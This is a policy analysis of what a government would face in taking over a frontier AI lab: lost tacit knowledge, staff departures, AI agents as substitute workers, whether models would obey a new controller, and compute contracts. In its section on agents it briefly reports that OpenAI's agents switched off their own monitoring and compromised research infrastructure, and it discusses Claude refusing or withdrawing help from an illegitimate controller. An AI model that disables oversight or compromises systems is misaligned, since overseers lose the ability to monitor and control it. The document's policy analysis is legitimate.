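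Exit interviews at an AI lab would have the same weakness, because departing researchers would describe what they thought was important and their successors would have to discover the rest. Some of the physicists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. A researcher who opposed a takeover could withhold knowledge this way in a handover meeting without disobeying any order.

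Collins studied only a few laboratories and one device, and the written instructions improved. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers. Even so, when one American university tried to follow these instructions, it began by telephoning the authors.

### Nuclear weapons designers and their judgment

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found something similar in a much larger enterprise when they interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of US nuclear weapons laboratories (MacKenzie, 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still needed judgment to know which of a program's approximations to trust. A new designer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the job. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook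 but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

Detailed plans did not make copying quick either. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb.

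The designers had reasons to exaggerate the importance of their judgment. As MacKenzie acknowledges, a ban on nuclear tests was threatening their work, and some of them were arguing against it. A crude weapon also demands less judgment than an advanced one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how, in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design the laboratory considered credible, though nobody built it.

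Capable newcomers can evidently get a long way using public knowledge if they only need a basic product. American designers were competing to get the largest explosion from the smallest weapon, which left little room for error. A lab trying to train the world's best model is in much the same position, but a government that would settle for a decent model could manage with less experienced people.

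### The material the United States had to learn to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American hydrogen bombs. The government stopped making it in 1989 and later dismantled most of the factory. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, had also kept few records of the process.

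NNSA saw the danger and planned three safeguards. It would open a new factory early enough to relearn the process, practice in a small pilot plant that still existed, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the factory opened about a year late. NNSA temporarily stopped funding the pilot plant because other programs had priority, and it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make something it had made before.

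In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the finished batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the problems had added $69 million to the cost. Of that, $22 million went to fixing Fogbank and $23 million to developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice.

The new Fogbank was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos journal, explains that the warhead depended on an impurity left by the old process. Nobody had recorded that the impurity mattered, so even careful instructions might have left it out.

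In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the work. The Center has argued that the audit showed bad management rather than a lack of expertise, and GAO did find that the factory's delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. Bad management and lost expertise probably both contributed, because the factory's late opening used up half the time that NNSA had set aside for relearning the process.

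A long custodial freeze could leave an AI lab in NNSA's position, with few people who still knew how to train a model. The equivalent of the pilot plant would be a small training run every month or so to keep the remaining staff in practice. Officials would be tempted to cut it, as NNSA did, because it would produce nothing needed that month. NNSA had to match a material in warheads designed decades earlier, but an AI lab might not need to recover its exact old method, since published methods would have improved in the meantime.

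Good records do help. Los Alamos still uses documents from Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made thousands of plutonium cores for weapons and whose staff wrote down every process in detail (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). But Los Alamos also employs plutonium specialists who can interpret those documents. A government that kept an AI developer's files but none of its researchers would get much less out of the files.

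### How much a team loses when one person dies

Economists have measured how much a person contributes by studying unexpected deaths rather than resignations, because people often leave teams that are already in trouble. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died early with similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator. After a star died, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall was larger for coauthors whose ideas were close to the star's, while working in the same building mattered less.

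Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors as well as stars. They used US tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than comparable inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The losses were mostly in close, long-standing teams. Colleagues at the same firm who had not invented anything with the person who died showed no similar decline.

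For a rough sense of scale, suppose a lab with a research staff of 200 loses four senior researchers, each with ten close collaborators who then accomplish 15 percent less. The collaborators' lost work equals that of six people, so the lab loses ten people's work in all, or 5 percent of the total.

The comparison with an AI lab is imperfect. These studies measure patents and journal articles, which take years to produce, so they provide little evidence about a lab's first few months after a departure. A takeover could also drive out several people with the same specialty, whereas a death usually removes one person from a team. And a researcher who resigns may join a competitor, so the lab could lose more of its lead than these figures suggest.

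A star's departure can also make room for others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more in the field afterward, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some research directors at AI labs presumably block ideas that would have worked. But the newcomers in these fields joined by choice, and a state-controlled lab might have more trouble attracting newcomers.

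### Decline without a walkout

The most detailed account of how these losses could build up comes from jhallard, who worries more about a slow decline than a mass resignation. He is an insider, but he invented the scenario's specifics and doesn't offer them as a prediction.

After the government forces the lab to retrain a model, work slows, a few senior researchers leave and reorganizations delay unrelated research. Fragile systems end up with people who don't fully understand them. Investors then worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to raise money for the computers it has already promised to pay for. The bailout that follows brings more classified work, which divides employees with security clearances from those without. By then the shares have fallen, and people who joined for the money leave too.

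There is good evidence that people work less well when they feel the authorities have treated them badly. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) studied New Jersey police whose pay disputes went to an arbitrator, who had to choose either the union's offer or the employer's. In the following months, police who had won solved about 12 percent more crimes per resident than police who had lost. Those who lost kept their jobs, and no one told them to slow down. The effect could be smaller at a lab, particularly among people whose work the government hadn't interfered with, because researchers may care more about their own projects than police officers do about arrest figures.

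Senior departures have done less damage than the scenario implies. Between May and September 2024, OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, the cofounder John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had helped run its alignment research, and Mira Murati announced that she was leaving. That September it released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, and it stayed among the leading developers. However, most of the work on that model came before the departures, and OpenAI could still recruit freely, which a lab under state control might not be able to do.

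A few departures also probably wouldn't slow a whole company. The inventor study by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell found losses among close collaborators but not among other colleagues. However, it examined single deaths, which don't usually prompt managers to reorganize a department. Reorganizing only the teams that had lost someone would probably contain much of the damage.

The claim about investors has held up least well. Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled between February and November 2026, despite its dispute with the Department of War. Investors either expected the company to keep its independence or cared more about its revenue. A takeover would frighten them much more than the dispute did, but a lab with as much cash as Anthropic wouldn't need a bailout soon.

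A long chain of events is less likely than any single event in it. If slower work, damaging departures, company-wide delays and a loss of funding each had a 70 percent chance of following from the step before, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. But a lab could lose its place at the frontier without running out of money. The lead changes so often that slower work and a few badly timed departures might be enough for a lab to fall behind.

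### How far copying and hiring can go

Rivals usually match an AI lab within months. They would need years if unwritten knowledge were as hard to rebuild in AI as in bomb design. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek's R1 reached similar scores the following January. DeepSeek also published its method, including two approaches that had failed, information that labs normally keep to themselves. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a simple number game for about $30 of computing.

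A number game is very different from a frontier model, but the typical lag of three to eight months for downloadable models supports the same conclusion. Knowledge moves between labs when people change jobs, as it did between Collins's laser builders. Followers also know that a result is possible before they attempt it, which spares them many dead ends, as MacKenzie points out about later nuclear programs.

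A lab that lost many of its best researchers could therefore probably still follow the leaders at some distance. Taking the lead would be much harder, because the leading lab has to choose between ideas that nobody has tested at full scale. For a government that wants to continue development, the difference between following and leading matters more than the number of people who leave.

Meta's recruiting in 2025 gives some evidence of how much AI talent a company can buy. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research organization. Over the summer it recruited around 50 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and other companies, but at least two of them returned to OpenAI within weeks.

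Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026, about 16 months after the hiring drive began. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of general ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Muse Wonder's score doesn't cover the Full version, which may be better. A smaller Meta model, Muse Ember, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

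Meta's recruits produced useful and very cheap models but had not caught up with the best lab. Meta had plenty of chips and could pay almost anything, so a government that tried to replace a departed team is unlikely to do as well. Meta's case is an imperfect test because the company was already behind when the hiring started and might have done much worse without it. Its recruits also came from labs with different methods and had to learn to work together. The inventor study suggests that shared experience is a large part of what makes a team productive. A state should therefore try harder to keep an intact team of eight than to hire eight top researchers from eight different places.

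### The nuclear staff dismissals of February 2025

Governments sometimes lose people they need because they don't know who those people are. On February 13, 2025, the US Energy Department dismissed staff at NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, during a drive to cut the federal workforce. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 people lost their jobs, while the department said fewer than 50 did. Those dismissed were probationary employees, who had recently joined or changed posts and had weaker legal protection. About 30 percent of the cuts were at the office for Pantex, the plant where technicians assemble nuclear warheads.

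According to NPR, managers could use no more than 200 characters to explain why a job mattered. NNSA's acting head started withdrawing the dismissals the next day, and only 28 stood. But the agency had trouble telling people they could come back, because it had already cut off their work email.

Officials had chosen people by employment status, which was easy to look up, but they needed to know what each person did. After a takeover, officials could make the same mistake by dismissing recent hires or by suspending everyone without a security clearance. A rule based on length of service would do particular harm at Anthropic, where most employees are recent hires.

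### Finding the tasks that depend on one or two people

A better method starts with managers listing the tasks whose failure would stop the service, endanger the model weights or delay research. The entries have to be specific. "Training" is too broad, while "restarting a large training run after chips fail" is about right. For each task, officials ask several people separately who did it last and who could do it alone.

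Software records can partly show which people a developer depends on. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated how many programmers each of 133 popular open-source projects could lose before it was in serious trouble. For 65 percent of the projects, the estimate was one or two. In a later study of 1,932 projects, Avelino and colleagues found that 41 percent of those that had lost all their main programmers survived because others took over. However, these records show who wrote the code, not who decided what to try. The surest way to check whether someone can fill in for an expert is to have them do the task while the expert is out of reach.

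The table shows how a lab might rank its tasks. The numbers of people and training times are invented. The departure rate is 12 percent a month, the higher of the two in the earlier example of a freeze. At that rate, a given person has a 54 percent chance of leaving within six months. If *n* people can do a task and they decide independently, the chance that all of them leave in that time is 0.54^*n*. The expected delay is that chance multiplied by the months needed to train a replacement.

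| Task | People who can do it alone | Chance all leave within six months | Months to train a replacement | Expected delay in months | Expected delay with one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mix of training data | 1 | 54% | 9 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Restarting a large training run after a fault | 2 | 29% | 6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Finding out why a whole cluster has slowed down | 2 | 29% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
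| Judging alerts about AI agents | 4 | 8% | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Running the billing system | 9 | 0.4% | 1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

Training a second person to choose the data would save more than two months of expected delay, more than adding a person to all four other tasks would save. The ranking depends on the goal. In a custodial freeze, for example, the lab would not choose training data, and the person who judges alerts would matter more.

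A second name in the table offers less protection than it appears to, because close colleagues often leave together. Choosing the backup from a different team helps. The last column also leaves out the months it takes to train the extra person. A retention payment for the only person who can choose the data should therefore cover at least nine months, with part of it due when the trainee can do the work alone.

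### Passing the knowledge on

Pairing a trainee with an expert is the best way to pass on unwritten skills. The trainee first watches the expert, then does the work with the expert watching, and finally does it alone. This takes up the expert's time when the lab can least spare it. Experts may also suspect, often correctly, that they are training their replacements. Officials could promise that nobody will lose a job or a project because they taught someone else, and could choose trainees the expert respects.

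Decision logs preserve some of what pairing misses. For each important choice, a researcher notes the alternatives, the reason for the choice, the expected result and what happened. Researchers should log failed experiments too, so their successors don't repeat them. Each entry should take only a few minutes, or busy people will write it badly. The lab should also keep the raw measurements and intermediate copies of each model, since researchers may not know which details matter, just as Fogbank's makers didn't know about an important impurity.

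The best test of the records is for a second team to repeat an old training run at a small scale, perhaps with 1 percent of the original compute. The team starts with only the documents and records every question it has to ask the original researchers, since each one marks a gap in the records. It then compares its model with one that the original researchers trained at the same scale. If the two models differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the second team has missed something.

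A small run won't reveal faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, so the second team should also take a shift on the next large run, if there is one. The rehearsal uses chips and people that the research needs, and the original team may resent it. But if the second team can't match the old model even with help, officials will find out before the original team leaves that they still need it, and they can try to persuade its members to stay.

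## Using AI agents to replace departing staff

If a state can't persuade staff to stay, it might hope that AI agents can do their work. The lab would already be running many agents. Two investigations in the autumn of 2026 measured how much agents contribute at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither directly measured how well agents could replace staff, because the staff were still working there.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task alone

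OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Results also varied widely by the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded alone 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing the code that serves models.

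OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices may have changed between March and October, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. The figures don't cover work that nobody delegates, which is probably a large part of what a senior researcher does.

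Over the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. Someone had to notice that the agent was going wrong and know what to tell it.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute. The team's present output already includes the agents' help, so it does not follow that agents could make up for four departures in a team of ten. Those departures would leave six people directing agents instead of ten. Agents can fill the gap only if the remaining staff can direct more of them, or if the agents improve.

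Agents appear to let one person do a wider range of work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes employees using agents for tasks outside their job descriptions, with non-technical staff taking on debugging and automation. Some OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The most likely replacement for a departed specialist is therefore a colleague in a related job who uses an agent. However, fewer people may now learn to fix broken experiments by hand.

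### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's published report mainly compares how fast Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of general capability has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew from March 2024 to October 2025.

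The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

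This guess can be used to roughly estimate how much the agents contribute. Suppose Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so losing the agents would slow progress by 40 percent. That is a big contribution, but the agents made it while working with people, so a government can't infer from it how fast they would improve the models with half the staff.

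A government might also find it hard to learn how dependent a lab still is on its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Officials who relied on a lab's own published account could easily be using information that was some months out of date.

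### Which departures agents could cover

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. A lab could rate its own tasks the same way before a takeover, and officials could compare the ratings with the list of tasks that only one or two people can do.

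The table below is a simpler exercise in which an employee who works 40 hours a week leaves and agents take over the work. Colleagues redo whatever the agents fail at, and checking the agents takes 10 percent of the time a person would have needed to do the work. If agents succeed at a share *p* of the work, colleagues have to find 40 × (1 − *p* + 0.1) hours a week. Each remaining member of a ten-person team is assumed to have eight hours a week to spare. The success rates are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented. For research choices and safety judgment, the table assumes that agents can do none of the work alone, so there is nothing to check.

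| Job group | Work that agents do alone | Weekly hours colleagues must find per departure | Departures a team of ten can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations: watching training runs | 79% | 12.4 | 3 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 25.6 | 2 |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 30 | 2 |
| Engineering: writing serving code | 25% | 34 | 1 |
| Research choices | None assumed | 40 | 1 |
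| Safety judgment | None assumed | 40 | 1 |

Agents help most in operations, but the 79 percent may not apply to the public service, which can fail in different ways from a training run. Team size also matters, because if only two people watch the runs and one leaves, the other has eight spare hours but needs more than 12. Agents are therefore least able to cover the small specialties where a departure does the most harm.

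The result for serving code is awkward for a government that only wants to keep the existing service running. In this example, a team of ten can manage after losing one member, with or without agents. The service could run on its old code for a while, but engineers would have to rewrite parts of that code if the lab lost some of its chips and had to switch to a different kind.

In research, agents can take over much of the execution, such as writing and running experiments. There is less evidence that they can take over choosing which experiments are worth the chips. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six groups, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence, because a decision about the next training run takes few words whoever makes it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale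 up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026) likewise reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Safety judgment is the riskiest job to hand over to agents. They can sort alerts, but a person should make the final decision, because OpenAI's agents have switched off their own monitoring. Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan reports, warns that the company's models increasingly perform its safety research and that misaligned behavior could undermine that research. The company added that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment. At OpenAI, heavier use of agents has so far come with more human safety work. Researchers' contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked, partly because of the July break-in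 at Hugging Face.

The table probably flatters the agents. Researchers tend to delegate the tasks that suit them, and an entire job includes many that don't.

### The case for waiting

These limits may not last. jhallard expects automation to reach support, operations and finance jobs first and software engineering next, and thinks nobody knows whether it will reach the core researchers. As the lower levels shrink, a few executives make more of the decisions, and a government can replace them or hold them personally liable. Staff therefore lose leverage over time, and a government that waits could take control without provoking ruinous departures. He calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome over a longer period.

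AI agents might be able to do the work of departing researchers fairly soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Extending a trend line is a crude way to forecast research judgment, which nobody measures well. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so cautious forecasts have recently been unreliable too.

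If the government waits until AI can run the research, staff who see their leverage shrinking have a reason to use that leverage early, for example by demanding that the company write limits on military use into its contracts. Waiting also suits a government that wants a productive asset much better than one that wants to prevent a disaster. If the government wants control because it fears what the next models could do, it would be waiting for the kind of AI it fears.

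jhallard also raises the main objection to his own argument. The last 50 people in the building may be the ones whose judgment no model can replicate, and they might keep enormous leverage indefinitely. OpenAI expects something similar to happen to the work itself, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks.

This would shift power toward the remaining staff, because each resignation would do more damage. Suppose 200 researchers share a lab's work equally. If 25 leave, the lab loses an eighth of its output. Now suppose agents do everything except make certain choices, which are left to 50 people, and the lab can work only as fast as those people make them. If 25 of the 50 leave, output halves, which is four times the loss from the same number of resignations.

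Officials could more easily identify everyone in a group of 50, and paying each of them $10 million a year would cost $500 million, compared with $3 billion for 300 people. But 50 people can also organize more easily. At the 29 percent tipping point from the earlier walkout model, 15 resignations would be enough to make the others resign too. Many of the 50 would probably be early employees who are already too rich for a bonus to matter much.

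Automation is likely to reduce most employees' leverage over the government while increasing it for a few. Waiting helps the government a lot if it wants a freeze or a maintained service, because these depend mainly on jobs that agents are learning to do. If it wants continued development, after several years it could depend more heavily on the consent of a smaller group of employees. That will change only when agents can also make the research choices.

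### An outage removes the agents too

Agents run on the models and computers that the state is taking over. If a fault, a lockout or a canceled lease stops those systems, the lab loses its substitute workers too. Agents that run on a broken cluster can't repair it, so human engineers have to, and there may be too few of them if people have left because agents could do their jobs.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July 2026. On July 20, it shut down the container service that provided isolated environments for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its newest models fell sharply while OpenAI, which still had its full staff, rebuilt its workflows.

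On August 7, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning for this class of model fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently moved much of their computing to models they could still use. As a partial remedy, a state could prepare for the same move by keeping an older model on a separate cluster, with its own logins and enough written instructions to help restart the main one.

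The lab could also buy access to a competitor's model, though the competitor might refuse. According to jhallard, staff at xAI used Claude for software development until Anthropic cut them off. A downloaded open-weight model avoids that risk but would be less capable than the lab's own agents. The lab should practice a recovery using only the backup model, since engineers used to a better model may not know what the older one gets wrong.

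Computing capacity also limits the use of agents, even when nothing is broken. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the higher figure comes to $5.75 million, more than four times the average yearly cost of an Anthropic employee. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of agent use had recently doubled about once a month, with no sign of use leveling off at a modest level. A lab pays much less than list price to run its own model, but the chips that run its agents can't serve paying customers at the same time.

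### Whether the model would work for a new controller

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. The constitution describes a "principal hierarchy" in which Anthropic generally gets the most trust, followed by the businesses that build products on Claude and then by users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this hierarchy, Anthropic wants it to openly withdraw its help and become passive. Its examples are the theft of the model's weights and an attempt by someone at Anthropic to train the model without authorization. Anthropic wants the same response if its own official processes engage in extreme misconduct.

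Even in these cases, Claude isn't supposed to deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown. If the training worked as intended, a state that Claude considered illegitimate would lose its substitute workforce but wouldn't face active resistance from it. The state could retrain the model to accept its control, but it would need post-training specialists, who may be among the staff the agents were supposed to replace.

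Anthropic's examples don't include a lawful government takeover. The company gives itself the final say over Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it claims any special wisdom. If Congress lawfully gave that responsibility to somebody else, the same reasoning would support accepting the new controller. The argument is strongest for an administrator who runs the company through its existing official processes. It is weaker if a department copies the weights and runs them elsewhere, because that could look a lot like theft to the model.

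The constitution also has a broader rule against helping anyone, including Anthropic, to concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people in power to account, and whether those people are acting openly. A takeover under a public statute, with a right to challenge it in court, would probably meet these criteria, while a secret seizure or one that defied a court order probably wouldn't. A takeover whose legality is still in dispute is harder to judge. In 2026 two courts reached opposite results on closely related actions against Anthropic within a month of each other, and different copies of Claude could also disagree, depending on which documents they had been given.

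Most routine work would probably continue, because an agent repairing a server usually has no evidence about who controls the company. Refusals are more likely when the task itself reveals a disputed purpose. In jhallard's scenario, Claude won't classify intercepted data that seems to contain private emails, because it can't rule out that the purpose is domestic surveillance. Claude is objecting to the task here, so it could refuse even if it fully accepted the government's authority.

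Anthropic intends some of this resistance. It argues in the constitution that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by making their cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people would have. A government that replaced protesting staff with Claude might therefore run into some of the same objections.

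How far Claude would behave this way is uncertain, because training doesn't reliably produce the behavior a developer describes, and the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones. Officials could test this by giving copies of the agents the real takeover order and ordinary tasks from each job group, then recording which tasks they decline. They should run these tests while the lab still has alignment researchers who can interpret the results. Hiding the takeover from the agents might keep them working for a time, but they would probably find mentions of it in the code, messages and documents they read for their work.

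## Keeping the computing capacity and paying for it

Human researchers and AI agents both need computers, and a frontier lab rents most of its computers from other companies. A government that took over the lab would inherit its leases and bills. The lab's suppliers might want to leave, raise their prices or see proof that somebody will pay them.

### Who owns the machines

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 and amended it before its shares began trading in November. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that cloud companies own the data centers and chips that Anthropic's models run on. As of its November 2 amendment, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and related infrastructure. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*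 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion from a further amendment on November 10.

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
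| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totaling $276.2 billion, even if it leaves the machines idle. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that these payments average about $34 billion a year. A custodial freeze wouldn't reduce them unless the cloud companies agreed to take back some of the capacity.

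Another $213.8 billion of the commitments is much less certain, because it covers deals that one side can end or that depend on a supplier first getting money, buildings or permits. For example, Cape Fear Advisors note that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Only about $4.3 billion of the uncertain part falls due in the year after September 2026. A government that took over in 2027 could keep the existing machines running but never receive much of the next generation.

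A new company, rather than Anthropic or a cloud company, will own some of the chips. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for the new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes two groups of lenders, one with first claim on the assets and one with second. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value, up to the amount that the first group lends.

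OpenAI's arrangements look similar, but most of what is known about them comes from its partners' announcements and press reports. In 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion from Oracle. At its site in Abilene, Texas, the data center developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle leases them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the finished capacity. A government that seized OpenAI would therefore depend on Oracle to keep paying its own landlord and lenders.

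xAI is the exception among the American labs. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and owns large clusters, so a state that took over the combined company would get many of the machines too. It would also get a rocket company.

### What the contracts would let suppliers do

Five kinds of contract clause matter in a takeover. Two of these are assignment clauses, which limit a company's right to transfer its contract, and default clauses, which set out what happens if the company fails to pay or becomes insolvent.

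| Clause | What could trigger it | What is public about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | The state acquires the shares or the power to choose the board | The cloud contracts' terms are unknown |
| Assignment | The state moves the contracts to a new company or a department | The cloud contracts' terms are unknown |
| Termination | One side gives notice or commits a serious breach | Anthropic's main exits and SpaceX's exit |
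| Default | The company misses payments or becomes insolvent | Parts of a chip lease, a credit agreement and Broadcom's loan |
| Lenders' rights | Lease payments stop | The outline of the $63 billion financing |

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists documents from the 33 exhibits to the October filing, but the cloud contracts are not among them. Anthropic filed its financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, but blacked out large parts of them, including chip prices and the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's money. Public summaries of the cloud deals explain when Anthropic can leave, but don't make clear whether Google could leave if the government appointed Anthropic's chief executive.

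Whether a takeover counts as a change of control would depend on the definition in each contract. The usual definitions could lead to different results for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, while an independent trust elects most of the directors. An administrator could take over the powers of both without any shares changing hands. A clause based on share ownership might not cover that, but one based on the power to direct management probably would.

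The legal form of the takeover also affects whether leases have to be assigned. If the state buys the company's shares, the company remains the tenant, and US courts generally don't treat the sale of shares as an assignment. If the state moves the work to a government department, the tenant on every lease has to change, and each supplier gets a chance to renegotiate. This is a strong reason to leave the company in place, even under full state ownership.

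Congress could use the takeover law to remove some of the risk that suppliers will end their contracts. The 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lets their administrator enforce most contracts, even those with a clause that ends them when an administrator takes over. The same rule for an AI lab would stop American suppliers from ending contracts because of the takeover itself. It wouldn't help if the state stopped paying, and a foreign court might ignore it.

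A default could make borrowing more expensive even if no supplier left. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on its chips, with interest added to the debt every quarter. The rate is normally 9 percent, but it is 13 percent for loans made during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On $10 billion of loans, first-year interest would be about $930 million at the lower rate and $1.36 billion at the higher one. Officials would need to know before the takeover whether it would start a Breach Period.

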